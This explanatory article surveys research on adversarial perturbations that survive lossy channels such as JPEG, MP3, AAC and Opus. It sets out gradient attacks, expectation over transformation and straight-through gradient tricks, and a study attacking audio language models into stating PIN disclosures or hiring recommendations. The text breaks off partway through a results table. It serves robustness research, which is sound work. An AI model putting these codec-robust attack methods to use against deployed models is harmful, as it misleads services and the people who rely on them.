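# Why adversarial examples sometimes survive codecs and transformations they were not trained on

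## Adversarial examples, lossy codecs and what "held-out" means

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model produce the wrong output. In the best-known case, a faint speckled pattern, called the perturbation, is added to a photograph of a panda. A person still sees a panda, but an image classifier labels it a gibbon. Slightly altering a recording can similarly make a speech recogniser transcribe it as a sentence that nobody in it spoke.

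Most files are altered before they reach a model. Messaging apps re-encode voice notes in the Opus format and streaming services convert uploads to AAC or MP3, as Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues note in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026), a study of language models that take sound as input. Websites shrink pictures and save them again as JPEG. A channel is any processing of this kind between the attacker's file and the model.

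Most channels discard information, and adversarial perturbations are faint by design, so they are often among the first things lost. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made a speech recogniser output any phrase they chose, but trivial changes to the file undid the effect. Some perturbations still work, without further adjustment, after passing through a channel that was not used to make them. Whether a perturbation survives depends on how the attacker found it and on what the channel removes.

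### Finding a perturbation

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input. A colour image 300 pixels square has 270,000 numbers, and a second of speech commonly has 16,000. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer, and the gradient of that loss shows which way to adjust each weight. An attacker with a copy of the network keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gradient shows which direction of change in each pixel value or audio sample raises the loss, and how steeply.

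*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why tiny changes to the input are enough to change a network's output. If a unit computes a weighted sum of its $n$ inputs, and no input can change by more than $\epsilon$, the most damaging perturbation moves every input by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down to match the sign of its weight. This shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight, so the shift grows with $n$ even though the limit on each input stays fixed. With 100,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the sum moves by 10. Random noise of the same size typically moves it by only about 0.03, because the changes mostly cancel. Real networks are only roughly linear, but the arithmetic suggests that a channel can disrupt a perturbation by scrambling its signs, even without removing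 its energy.

The one-step attack that follows from this argument is the fast gradient sign method. It comes in two forms, which *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, sets side by side:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big) \qquad \text{(untargeted)}$$

$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y^*)\big) \qquad \text{(targeted)}$$

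Here $L$ is the loss, $y$ the correct label and $y^*$ the wrong label the attacker wants. An untargeted attack increases the loss on $y$ and accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack decreases the loss on $y^*$, which is harder. Carlini and Wagner point out that untargeted attacks on speech recognisers are rarely useful, because getting one to write "sentense" for "sentence" already counts as success.

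Stronger attacks take many small steps, recomputing the gradient after each and clipping the total change to the size limit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes this refinement and notes that it outperforms a single step. For images, the limit is usually the largest change to any one pixel. For audio, Carlini and Wagner measured loudness as the perturbation's peak in decibels relative to the peak of the carrier, the ordinary speech or music to which it is added. Across 100 speech clips with ten target phrases each, they reached every target exactly, with a perturbation averaging −31 dB, or about one thirty-fifth of the carrier's peak amplitude. Single steps could cause only untargeted errors, not a chosen phrase.

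### What a lossy audio codec does to a sound

A codec consists of an encoder that compresses a signal and a decoder that rebuilds it. A lossy codec rebuilds only an approximation, and a good one places its errors where listeners will not notice them.

The encoder cuts the sound into short overlapping frames and converts each frame into frequency coefficients, usually with the modified discrete cosine transform (MDCT). It then groups the coefficients into bands that are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly as the inner ear does.

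The encoder next accounts for masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones close to it in frequency. Masking also continues after the loud sound ends, for roughly 50 to 200 milliseconds according to *How audio compression works*, an explainer by the software company Fora Soft. The encoder uses a model of masking to estimate how much error each frequency band can carry without listeners hearing it. It then allocates many bits to bands where errors would be audible and few or none to well-masked bands.

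Quantisation, the step that loses information, rounds each coefficient to a grid, and more bits allow a finer grid. Suppose a band's grid has a spacing of 10. A coefficient of 47 rounds to 50, and if a perturbation raises it to 49, it still rounds to 50, so the perturbation disappears. A coefficient of 44 rounds to 40, but the same perturbation raises it to 46, which rounds to 50, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 10. Quantisation therefore erases a perturbation much smaller than the grid spacing in most coefficients and enlarges it in a few. The decoder inverts the transform on the rounded values and overlaps the frames, but it cannot recover what the rounding removed.

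*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) used auditory masking to hide perturbations beneath louder parts of the carrier. The attack had a 100% targeted success rate, and a human study confirmed that the perturbations were effectively imperceptible. But codecs also save bits on sound below the masking threshold, so in principle, the better an attacker hides a perturbation this way, the more vulnerable it is to compression.

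### How Opus, MP3 and AAC-LC differ

MP3, which dates from 1993, passes the signal through a bank of 32 equal-width filters and then applies an MDCT to each filter's output, giving 576 coefficients per block. AAC-LC, the "low complexity" and most common version of AAC, drops the filter bank and uses a single MDCT with 1,024 coefficients, so it resolves frequency more finely. In both formats, the encoder uses its masking model to choose the grid spacing for each band and stores that spacing in the file as a scale factor. The standards specify the file format and the decoder but leave the masking model largely to whoever programs the encoder, so two MP3 encoders at the same bitrate can discard different parts of the signal.

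Opus, published in 2012 by the internet standards body IETF, combines two older codecs. SILK handles speech at low bitrates, using linear prediction to estimate each sample from earlier ones and then coding the error. CELT handles music and higher bitrates with an MDCT. A hybrid mode uses SILK up to 8 kHz and CELT above that. Changing the bitrate can therefore switch the algorithm, and pure SILK mode removes everything above 8 kHz.

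Unlike MP3 and AAC, CELT allocates bits without needing scale factors in the file. *High-Quality, Low-Delay Music Coding in the Opus Codec* (Valin, Maxwell and colleagues, 2013) describes how the encoder first stores the energy of every band, after which the encoder and decoder run the same allocation function on information they share. This keeps the ratio of signal to error nearly constant within each band and codes low frequencies more finely than high ones. The default allocation doesn't account for masking between neighbouring bands, or for pure tones masking less than noise, but the encoder can compensate by tilting the whole allocation or boosting a single band.

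When a band gets too few bits, CELT codes no detail there. The decoder fills the band with a copy of lower-frequency coefficients, scaled to the stored energy. The slides that Valin and colleagues presented with the paper give the cut-off as 3/16 of a bit per coefficient. A perturbation in such a band still affects the overall loudness but entirely loses its pattern, which most attacks depend on.

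### JPEG and neural codecs

JPEG works the same way but with a cruder model of perception. The encoder separates brightness from colour, usually halves the resolution of the colour, and cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. A cosine transform turns each block into 64 coefficients, from the block's average up to its finest texture. The encoder divides each coefficient by an entry in a fixed table and rounds the result. The entries are larger for fine texture, so it loses the most precision, and the quality setting scales the whole table. Ordinary JPEG uses the same table for every block, so it rounds a busy patch of grass as coarsely as a clear sky, whereas an audio codec adapts its allocation to the carrier from one moment to the next.

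A neural codec replaces most of this engineering with trained networks. In EnCodec, as Roh and colleagues describe it, an encoder network turns sound sampled at 24 kHz into 75 frames a second, each a list of 128 numbers. These lists are the codec's latent representation. The quantiser finds the entry nearest to each list in a learned codebook, subtracts that entry from the list, looks up the remainder in another codebook, and so on. The file stores only the entry numbers, and a decoder network turns the summed entries back into a waveform. What such a codec keeps depends on its architecture, its training data and the loss its designers chose, rather than on a hand-written masking curve or table of bands. Of two later designs, Mimi runs at only 12.5 frames a second and reserves one codebook for the content of speech, while DAC (the Descript Audio Codec) has a deeper encoder and different codebooks.

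### Optimising through a channel

An attacker who knows which channels a file will meet can put them inside the optimisation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard method, expectation over transformation or EoT. The attacker chooses a distribution $T$ of channels and looks for the altered input $x'$ that does best on average after them:

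$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon$$

$P(y^* \mid t(x'))$ is the probability the model gives to the target $y^*$ after the altered input $x'$ passes through channel $t$, and $d$ measures how different the altered and original inputs look after both pass through that channel. The attacker can't compute the average over channels exactly, but the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can draw a few channels at random at each step and follow their mean gradient.

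Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues did this for 1,000 images with random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness changes and noise. Over 1,000 new random draws of these transformations for each image, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. A wider range of channels generally requires a larger perturbation.

Rotation and brightness changes have usable gradients, but a codec does not because it rounds values. The graph of rounding is a staircase, with zero slope everywhere except at the jumps. Backpropagation multiplies slopes together, so the gradient reaching the input is also zero, and the attacker can't use it to tell which way to change the input. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, faced this problem with artificial neurons that switch fully on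 or off. One of their remedies, which they named the straight-through estimator, was to copy the gradient across the switch as if it were not there.

For a codec, the trick is to run the real encoder and decoder forwards and pretend, when computing gradients, that the output equals the input. Roh and colleagues write it for Opus at bitrate $b$ as

$$C_b(x) = x + \mathrm{stopgrad}\big(\mathrm{Opus}_b(x) - x\big)$$

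where stopgrad marks a quantity that the gradient calculation treats as constant. In the forward direction the two copies of $x$ cancel and leave genuine Opus output. In the backward direction only the first $x$ counts, and its slope is 1. The pretence is tolerable because a codec's output does resemble its input. Any single step may point slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors tend to average out. Carlini and Wagner had already used the estimator to get perturbations through MP3, at the cost of making them about 15 dB louder.

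The straight-through estimator is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a family of methods that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. In BPDA, the attacker runs the true function on the forward pass and differentiates any smooth function that resembles it on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function on both passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

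An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. An oblivious attack ignores the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats oblivious tests as little more than a sanity check, because it is easy to stop an attacker who does not know about the defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's language models, finds that many academic evaluations still rely on non-adaptive attacks.

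### Three grades of "held-out"

A held-out channel is one that played no part in optimising the perturbation. Researchers use the term for tests of very different difficulty. In one of the weaker tests, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues checked some of their perturbations on 100 "held out" random transformations. These were fresh draws from the same distribution they had optimised over, and they used the results to pick a setting. Such a test guards against memorising particular draws but gives little evidence about other kinds of channel.

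The mildest case that counts as held-out is a new setting of the same codec. Roh and colleagues optimised over Opus at five bitrates from 16 to 128 kbps and also tested at 192. A higher bitrate normally means finer rounding, so 192 kbps should be gentler than anything in the training range. A perturbation optimised only at high bitrates and then tested at 16 kbps would instead undergo coarser rounding and perhaps a switch to SILK.

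Running a perturbation optimised on Opus through a new codec of the same kind, such as MP3 or AAC-LC, is a more serious test. These codecs use different transforms, bands and masking models, but all are designed to preserve what people hear. A perturbation in the part of the signal that Opus encodes accurately may therefore survive MP3 as well.

That reason does not apply to a new kind of transformation. Blurring, cropping and recolouring a picture have no common aim, so a perturbation that survives one may not survive another. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) treats known and unknown sets of transformations as separate threat models. For the unknown case, it proposes optimising over a set of simple "primitive" transformations to try to cover the rest. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines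 one set for generating perturbations and another for testing, along with a validation set for learning which transformations to train on. It allows the generating and testing sets to overlap, so an average over the test set can mix results for transformations used to generate the perturbation with results for new ones.

The boundaries between these grades are not sharp. A neural codec serves the same purpose as Opus but works in an almost entirely different way, so it could count as either a new codec or a new kind of transformation.

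Transfer to another codec is different from transfer to another model, where the channel may stay the same while the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues discuss image examples that fool several classifiers with different designs and training data, and Carlini and Wagner left open whether audio examples also transfer between models. Roh and colleagues' perturbations transferred to new codecs but did not work on the other models they tried, so one kind of transfer does not guarantee the other.

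In a held-out test, the attack is adaptive to the channel it was optimised for and oblivious to the one it is tested on. If the perturbation survives, the test channel was a weak defence even against an attacker who had not prepared for it. Failure is weaker evidence about the defence, because an attacker who added that channel to the optimisation might still get through.

### Success rate and retention

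The success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker's goal is met. Retention compares that rate with and without the channel:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{success rate after the channel}}{\text{success rate with no channel}}$$

Two hypothetical attacks show why both success after the channel and retention matter. Attack A succeeds on 90% of files with no channel and on 45% after MP3 compression, a retention of 50%. Attack B drops from 30% to 27%, a retention of 90%. A is the greater threat to a service that receives MP3s because it still succeeds more often after compression, but B is the better starting point for studying what makes a perturbation durable because it loses so little of its original success. A paper that reports only success after the channel would make A seem more robust than B, and one that reports only retention would hide that A is the greater threat.

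The closest published measure to retention is the destruction rate, the fraction of working adversarial images that stop working after a transformation. Kurakin and colleagues introduced it, and *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) also uses it. Retention is nearly the complement of the destruction rate, but it also counts files that fail on their own and succeed after the channel, so it can exceed 100%.

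Retention is unreliable when the starting rate is low. With 100 files, B's whole loss is three files, and a rerun could easily halve or double it. Untargeted attacks are also harder to assess because the channel may cause errors by itself. In the image experiment by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, the classifier got only 70.0% of the unperturbed pictures right after the random transformations, so an untargeted "attack" that changed nothing would have scored about 30%. The classifier gave the randomly chosen target label only 0.01% of the time, so targeted success is much easier to credit to the perturbation.

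Papers also differ in what they count as success. Carlini and Wagner required the transcript to match the target exactly, while Roh and colleagues required the target to appear word for word somewhere in the model's reply, so their raw success rates are not comparable. Retention is less affected because its numerator and denominator use the same criterion.

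## The first tests with JPEG and MP3, 2016 to 2022

Early attacks on neural networks gave the altered file directly to the model. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether attacks on Inception v3, an image classifier, survived printing and photography. They printed the altered pictures, photographed the pages with a hand-held phone in ordinary indoor light, cropped out each picture and classified it again. They had not optimised the perturbations to survive these steps or any other transformation, so printing and photography served as a held-out channel.

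They compared the one-step fast gradient sign method with two iterative attacks. The basic iterative method steps away from the correct label, and the least-likely-class method steps towards the label to which the classifier gives the lowest probability. For each attack they used 102 random pictures, and then another 102 that the classifier misread with a probability of at least 0.8 before printing. These are the destruction rates when no pixel could change by more than 16 levels out of 255:

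| Attack | Random pictures | Confidently misread pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign (one step) | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The one-step attack's retention on the random pictures was close to 100%, despite a destruction rate of 12.5%. The classifier mislabelled 63.7% of the altered files and 63.6% of their photographs, because photographing the pictures restored the correct label for some and caused errors on others. Photographing also raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 14.7% to 20.2%. For the least-likely-class attack, the destruction rate probably understates the attacker's loss. Kurakin and colleagues counted an image as destroyed only if the correct label came back, so an image that changed from the attacker's chosen label to another wrong label still counted as a survivor.

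Kurakin and colleagues attributed this to fine detail. An iterative attack can choose each pixel's change to suit the changes already made to the others. This fools the classifier more reliably, but it depends on many small changes staying in the right relation, so a channel that disturbs some of them can spoil the effect of the rest. The pictures that were misread with high confidence support this explanation. For both iterative attacks, they survived less often, although one would expect them to survive better. Kurakin's group suggested that these attacks reach high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" that photography breaks.

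The experiment did not control for perturbation size, which complicates the comparison. The one-step method changes nearly every pixel by the full 16 levels, while the iterative attacks did not always reach that limit. A larger perturbation should survive better whatever its structure.

A follow-up test on 1,000 images used single digital transformations instead of a camera. Changes in brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative examples, and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, added noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% of the examples from iterative attacks, though none destroyed every example. This fits the fine-detail account fairly well, since brightening a picture leaves the pattern of differences between neighbouring pixels mostly intact and blurring does not.

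### JPEG as a defence

Later in 2016, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy asked in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* whether JPEG compression could repair adversarial images. Classifiers learn almost entirely from images that were once JPEGs. An adversarial perturbation probably moves an image outside that set, where training never constrained the network's outputs, and recompressing the image might move it back.

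"A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images" (2016) tested one-step attacks against the OverFeat network, using labelled photographs from the ImageNet validation set. It compressed the attacked images at JPEG quality 75 and measured the probability that the network gave to the label it had chosen for the clean image. That probability averaged about 0.6 on clean images. Changing each pixel by one intensity level cut it to below 0.15, and JPEG brought it back to just over 0.4. With changes of five or ten levels, which are still barely visible, JPEG hardly helped. JPEG's rounding would explain this difference, because it can remove small changes but tends to preserve larger ones.

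Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether any disturbance as large as JPEG's would have worked equally well. They took the change that JPEG had made to each image, shuffled it randomly across the pixels, and added the shuffled version instead. The images stayed adversarial, so the repair depended on where JPEG made its changes as well as on how large they were. The researchers wrote that they did not yet understand why JPEG worked.

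Georgia Tech's project page *Defending AI with JPEG Compression* argues that JPEG can protect classifiers because people cannot see most perturbations and JPEG discards what people cannot see. The project also proposed retraining classifiers on JPEGs of several qualities and combining their answers. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested JPEG among several transformations and credited the strength of the two best to randomness and the lack of a usable gradient. JPEG also lacks a usable gradient, but it is not random.

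Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, compared JPEG with its successor, JPEG2000, which leaves no block edges because it applies a wavelet transform to the whole picture instead of a cosine transform to small blocks. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 images, then compressed the attacked images so that both formats changed them by the same amount. JPEG2000 gave higher accuracy in nine of the sixteen comparisons and JPEG in six, with one tie, so neither was consistently better. The amount of compression mattered more than the choice of format. Against the basic iterative attack, accuracy was 1.6% with no compression, 3.1% with light JPEG and 45.2% with heavier JPEG.

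JPEG2000 did do clearly better when they compressed every image as far as their tools allowed, with 51.1% against JPEG's 22.9% on the same attack. But the JPEG2000 files were then about 5 KB and the JPEGs 9 to 11.5 KB, so the two formats were no longer compressing the images by the same amount.

Aydemir and colleagues attributed the gains to the loss of high frequencies. This is plausible because both formats round fine texture most coarsely. But heavier compression also coarsens the low frequencies, and they did not test a filter that removed only high frequencies. They also did not report accuracy on unattacked images at these settings, so compression may have caused some of the remaining errors.

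### Attacks that included JPEG

In all of these tests, the attacker had optimised without JPEG. In *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, Shin and Song put a differentiable approximation of JPEG inside the target model and optimised through several compression levels at once. Against a model defended by JPEG, their images succeeded up to 691 times as often as those from the baseline attack. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, the baseline must have succeeded less than 0.15% of the time in that case, and a test with the baseline alone would have made the defence look almost perfect.

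Athalye and colleagues then attacked Guo and colleagues' defences. For JPEG, they needed only the straight-through estimator. Against the strongest defence, their targeted attack succeeded 100% of the time and cut the classifier's accuracy to 0%, using the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered.

Severe JPEG compression can still make such an attacker less successful. *Feature Distillation* (2018) reports that under BPDA a classifier's accuracy was 0% with JPEG at quality 75 and 45% at quality 10, but its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 78% to 61%. The paper attributes the attack's success at quality 75 to a large component of the BPDA perturbation at the lowest frequency, which JPEG removes only if it rounds that frequency very coarsely. If so, Aydemir and colleagues' explanation holds for perturbations made without JPEG but may not hold for those optimised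 to pass through it.

### MP3 and speech recognition

In 2018, before much of the work on MP3 compression as a defence, Carlini and Wagner made adversarial perturbations that survived it. This required an extra 15 dB of distortion, which would bring their average perturbation to roughly a sixth of the original audio's peak. Robustness to random noise required only about 10 dB extra. They gave no bitrate or success rate for the MP3 test and tried no other codec.

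Roh and colleagues introduced an attack on a neural codec's latent representation in 2026 and wrote that no existing attack had demonstrated robustness to codec compression. Their comparison of earlier work lists Carlini and Wagner's attack as having no codec evaluation. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 result contradicts both statements, though the first may still be true of attacks on language models that take sound as input.

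Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues tested MP3 as a defence in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020). They trained four speech recognisers, one on uncompressed speech and three on MP3s of different bitrates, and attacked each with an untargeted one-step perturbation. They computed this perturbation on the recogniser's input features, a table of energy by time and frequency, so they had to convert the altered features back into sound before compressing it.

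The recogniser trained on uncompressed speech got 17.8% of characters wrong on clean recordings and 70.5% wrong on the attacked features. Converting the features to sound lowered this to 62.2%, and MP3 compression at 24 kbps lowered it to 57.4%. Across the four recognisers, the conversion lowered the error rate by more than 8 percentage points and MP3 by 5 to 7. The reductions of about 19% to 21% reported in the paper combine the two steps, so most of the improvement came from the conversion. After both steps, the error rate still averaged 38 points higher than on clean speech.

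As a control, Andronic and colleagues added white, pink, brown or babble noise to clean speech, and MP3 compression made the transcripts worse every time. With white noise 10 dB below the speech, compression raised the error rate from 32.7% to 51.2%. Even with noise 30 dB below the speech, it added 7 to 10 points. MP3 was therefore damaging the speech while it weakened the attack, so the net gain of about 5 points for this recogniser probably understates how much of the attack it undid.

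*MP3 Compression as a Means to Improve Robustness against Adversarial Noise* (Andronic, 2020), the thesis behind the paper, adds that errors fell further when the attacked audio came from a different format than the recogniser's training data. If each perturbation was specific to the recogniser trained on its own format, that test changed the model as well as the channel.

These perturbations were very different from Carlini and Wagner's. Most were stronger than the speech itself before compression, they didn't target a specific phrase, and nobody had optimised them to survive MP3. The study therefore measures MP3's effect on a crude attack, and Carlini and Wagner had already shown that a better one could survive compression.

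### Seven codec settings and speaker recognition

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested many more channels and attacks in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*. Their speaker-recognition system had ten people enrolled and correctly identified who was talking in 99.8% of 1,000 test recordings. The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong name counted as a success.

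They tested 22 transformations, including seven codec settings: Opus, the older speech codecs Speex and AMR, and both MP3 and AAC at constant and variable bitrates. A constant-bitrate encoder gets the same number of bits for every second of sound, while a variable-bitrate encoder keeps the quality roughly steady by using more bits for passages that need them.

In the first round, the attackers did not account for the codec. The table gives success rates for three of the attacks, next to the errors that each codec caused without an attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps (ten here) within a size limit. The minimal attack searches for the quietest perturbation that works. Both are white-box attacks, which use the model's internals. FAKEBOB is a black-box attack, in which the attacker can only submit recordings and read the model's output.

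| Codec setting | Errors with no attack | PGD | Minimal attack | FAKEBOB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 100% | 93.5% | 80.2% |
| MP3, variable | 0.4% | 100% | 12.6% | 68.0% |
| AAC, variable | 0.2% | 100% | 10.3% | 65.4% |
| MP3, 24 kbps | 3.6% | 100% | 12.4% | 28.9% |
| AAC, 15 kbps | 7.3% | 97.2% | 16.4% | 23.6% |
| Speex, 11 kbps | 6.2% | 92.8% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| AMR, 6.6 kbps | 3.2% | 93.6% | 5.2% | 5.8% |
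| Opus, 8 kbps | 11.4% | 82.6% | 16.0% | 12.5% |

The same codec could look like a strong defence or no defence at all, depending on the attack. After MP3 at 24 kbps, retention was 100% for PGD and 13% for the minimal attack. Loudness explains part of the difference, since the minimal attack's perturbations were about 53 dB below the speech and PGD's were about 33 dB below. But FAKEBOB's perturbations survived far less often than PGD's despite being slightly louder, at 31 dB below the speech.

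Chen and colleagues attributed this to how far each attack continued after it first succeeded. FAKEBOB stops as soon as the system identifies the wrong speaker, when that speaker's score leads by only about 0.1. PGD keeps going, and after ten steps the wrong speaker led by about 46. A codec that shifts the scores slightly can therefore reverse FAKEBOB's result but not PGD's. When they made the minimal attack also aim for a large lead, its perturbations became about as loud as FAKEBOB's, and its success rate after 24 kbps MP3 compression rose from 12.4% to 99.6%.

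This result is hard to reconcile with Kurakin and colleagues' account. In their photographs, the one-step attack survived best, and high confidence made iterative attacks more fragile. In the speaker study, the one-step attack retained 81% of its success after 24 kbps MP3 and 56% after Opus, while PGD, an iterative attack, retained 100% and 83%. Taking many steps therefore does not make a perturbation fragile in general. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results. A camera shifts and warps the picture as well as changing its pixel values, the speaker model was a statistical model rather than a deep network, and a probability of 0.8 may reflect a much smaller lead than PGD achieved.

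Variable-bitrate encoding harmed clean speech least but also did least to stop attacks. When the minimal attack aimed for a modest lead, it succeeded 94.1% of the time after variable-bitrate AAC and 28.2% after constant-bitrate AAC. Chen and colleagues suggested that variable-bitrate encoders follow human hearing more closely and so preserve more of the sound, including the perturbation. But they set these encoders by quality level and the others by bitrate, and the variable-bitrate output was much closer to the original recording, so the attacks may have survived more often because the compression was lighter.

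### Why BPDA failed on some codecs

In the second round, the attackers knew the codec. Their white-box attacks used BPDA with the identity function (the straight-through estimator), which worked well on variable-bitrate files. The system's accuracy under the minimal attack fell by 70.1 points with AAC and 59.8 with MP3, while the perturbation became at most about 4 dB louder relative to the speech.

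On the constant-bitrate codecs, attacks with a fixed size limit did no better with BPDA than when they ignored the codec. The minimal attack, which has no such limit, succeeded more often with BPDA, but only with perturbations about 18 dB louder for MP3 and 20 dB louder for AAC. Chen and colleagues noted that this is close to the 15 dB increase Carlini and Wagner needed.

The estimator relies on the codec's output resembling its input, and the constant-bitrate codecs changed the waveform far more than the variable-bitrate ones. Chen and colleagues also thought the output no longer lined up with the input in time. That would be a serious problem, because the estimator copies the gradient for each output sample to the input sample in the same position. At 16,000 samples a second, one cycle of a 1 kHz tone lasts 16 samples. If the output is 8 samples late, the gradient at that frequency has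 the wrong sign, and each step makes the attack worse.

Chen and colleagues blamed the misalignment on bit allocation. This is not very convincing, since bit allocation controls how precisely a codec stores each part of the sound, not when it plays. An untrimmed processing delay would also misalign the signals and would be easy to correct. They suggested realigning the two signals or finding a closer approximation than the identity function, but left both for later work.

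The pattern was reversed for the black-box attacks. FAKEBOB estimates a gradient by submitting many slightly noisy copies of a recording and comparing the scores. When Chen and colleagues ran these queries through the constant-bitrate codecs, the system's accuracy dropped by 53.3 points for AAC and 16.9 for MP3. With variable bitrate, the codec-aware version did worse than the version that ignored the codec, probably because small changes to the recording altered the bitrate and made the scores jump. They concluded that variable bitrate makes compression more resistant to adaptive black-box attacks. But an attacker could still use the perturbations made without the codec, which succeeded 68.0% of the time through variable-bitrate MP3. A defence should be judged against the best available attack, and the adaptive attack's worse result here is evidence that its optimiser worked poorly.

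### Optimising for one channel and testing on another

The failure of an attack that ignores the codec is little evidence of how well a codec-aware attack would work. Even an adaptive attack may fail only because it used a poor gradient.

The studies also did not test whether adversarial examples optimised for one codec survive a different one. Their attackers either optimised for no channel, or optimised for a codec and tested on that same codec, sometimes at several settings. Carlini and Wagner did not test their MP3-hardened files on AAC, and Chen and colleagues did not test the perturbations they had optimised through one codec on the other six.

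*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* came closest to testing whether adversarial images survive transformations they were not trained on. Its attack averages gradients over copies of the image with random noise added, which in effect trains the perturbation to withstand only noise. The resulting images survived rotation, blur and JPEG much more often than those from ordinary attacks, even though they were tested on a different network from the one attacked. A perturbation that tolerates random noise cannot depend heavily on exact pixel values, so the result agrees with Kurakin and colleagues' idea that fragile perturbations rely on fine detail.

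## A perturbation trained on Opus and tested on MP3

Roh and colleagues optimised perturbations to survive Opus, then passed the finished files through MP3 and AAC-LC without further adjustment, a test the earlier studies had left out. They attacked three open models that take a recording and a written instruction and reply in text: Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni from Alibaba, and Audio Flamingo 3 from Nvidia. The attacks were white-box and did not change the models.

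### How the attack works

Roh and colleagues built this latent attack on EnCodec. They encoded the carrier, added the perturbation to the latent representation, and decoded the sum. They skipped EnCodec's quantiser, which might have rounded the perturbation away. The result is an ordinary uncompressed sound file, and EnCodec is not used after that.

A second of sound has 9,600 numbers in EnCodec's latent representation and 24,000 samples in the waveform. A latent attacker therefore has fewer numbers to adjust than a waveform attacker, and each one shapes a short stretch of sound instead of a single sample. The objective is

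$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{b}\Big[L\big(f(R(C_b(D(E(x)+\delta)))),\, y^*\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

$E$ and $D$ are EnCodec's encoder and decoder, $x$ is the carrier and $\delta$ is the perturbation. $C_b$ is Opus at bitrate $b$, with its gradient approximated by the straight-through estimator, and $R$ resamples the sound to the rate that the model $f$ accepts. The loss $L$ falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each successive piece of the target text $y^*$. Averaging over $b$ is EoT with Opus at 16, 24, 32, 64 and 128 kbps as the five channels. Some optimisation steps leave Opus out, partly because its approximate gradients are noisy and partly so that the file also works uncompressed. The limit $\epsilon$ applies to each number in the latent representation, so it does not directly limit how loud the perturbation is.

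The targets came from three imagined uses of these models:

- **Banking.** The carriers were routine customer requests in English, and the targets were sentences such as a PIN disclosure or a transfer confirmation.
- **Job interviews.** Under-qualified candidates spoke in 25 English and 24 Mandarin recordings, and the target was a strong recommendation to advance them.
- **Music screening.** For 40 clips the target declared the track human-made, and for another 45 it reported no copyright match.

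An attack succeeded only if the reply contained the target sentence word for word, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, so one wrong digit in a PIN counted as a failure. Roh and colleagues did not connect the models to a bank or a hiring system, so a success means only that the model wrote the target sentence.

The size of the banking set is unclear. The main text reports 50 speech carriers, but the appendix describes 25 clips paired with 50 targets. The results include a 74% success rate, which is impossible with 25 trials, so there were probably 50 attacked files, perhaps made from only 25 recordings. If so, the 50 results are less independent than results from 50 separate recordings would be.

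The results tables also have no row for unperturbed clips. This matters most for music, because a model might call a track human-made without any attack. But with Roh and colleagues' smallest perturbations and Opus compression at 16 kbps, the target phrases for music appeared in at most 4.4% of replies, so the models rarely produced these exact phrases on their own.

### Results at 64 kbps and above

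These are the success rates at the middle of three perturbation sizes, which Roh and colleagues used for their main results. The number of attacked files is in brackets.

| Task | Model | No codec | Opus 64 kbps | MP3 64 kbps | Opus 128 kbps | MP3 128 kbps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (50) | Qwen2-Audio | 88.0% | 80.0% | 74.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni | 82.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
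| | Audio Flamingo 3 | 44.0% | 40.0% | 24.0% | 48.0% | 38.0% |
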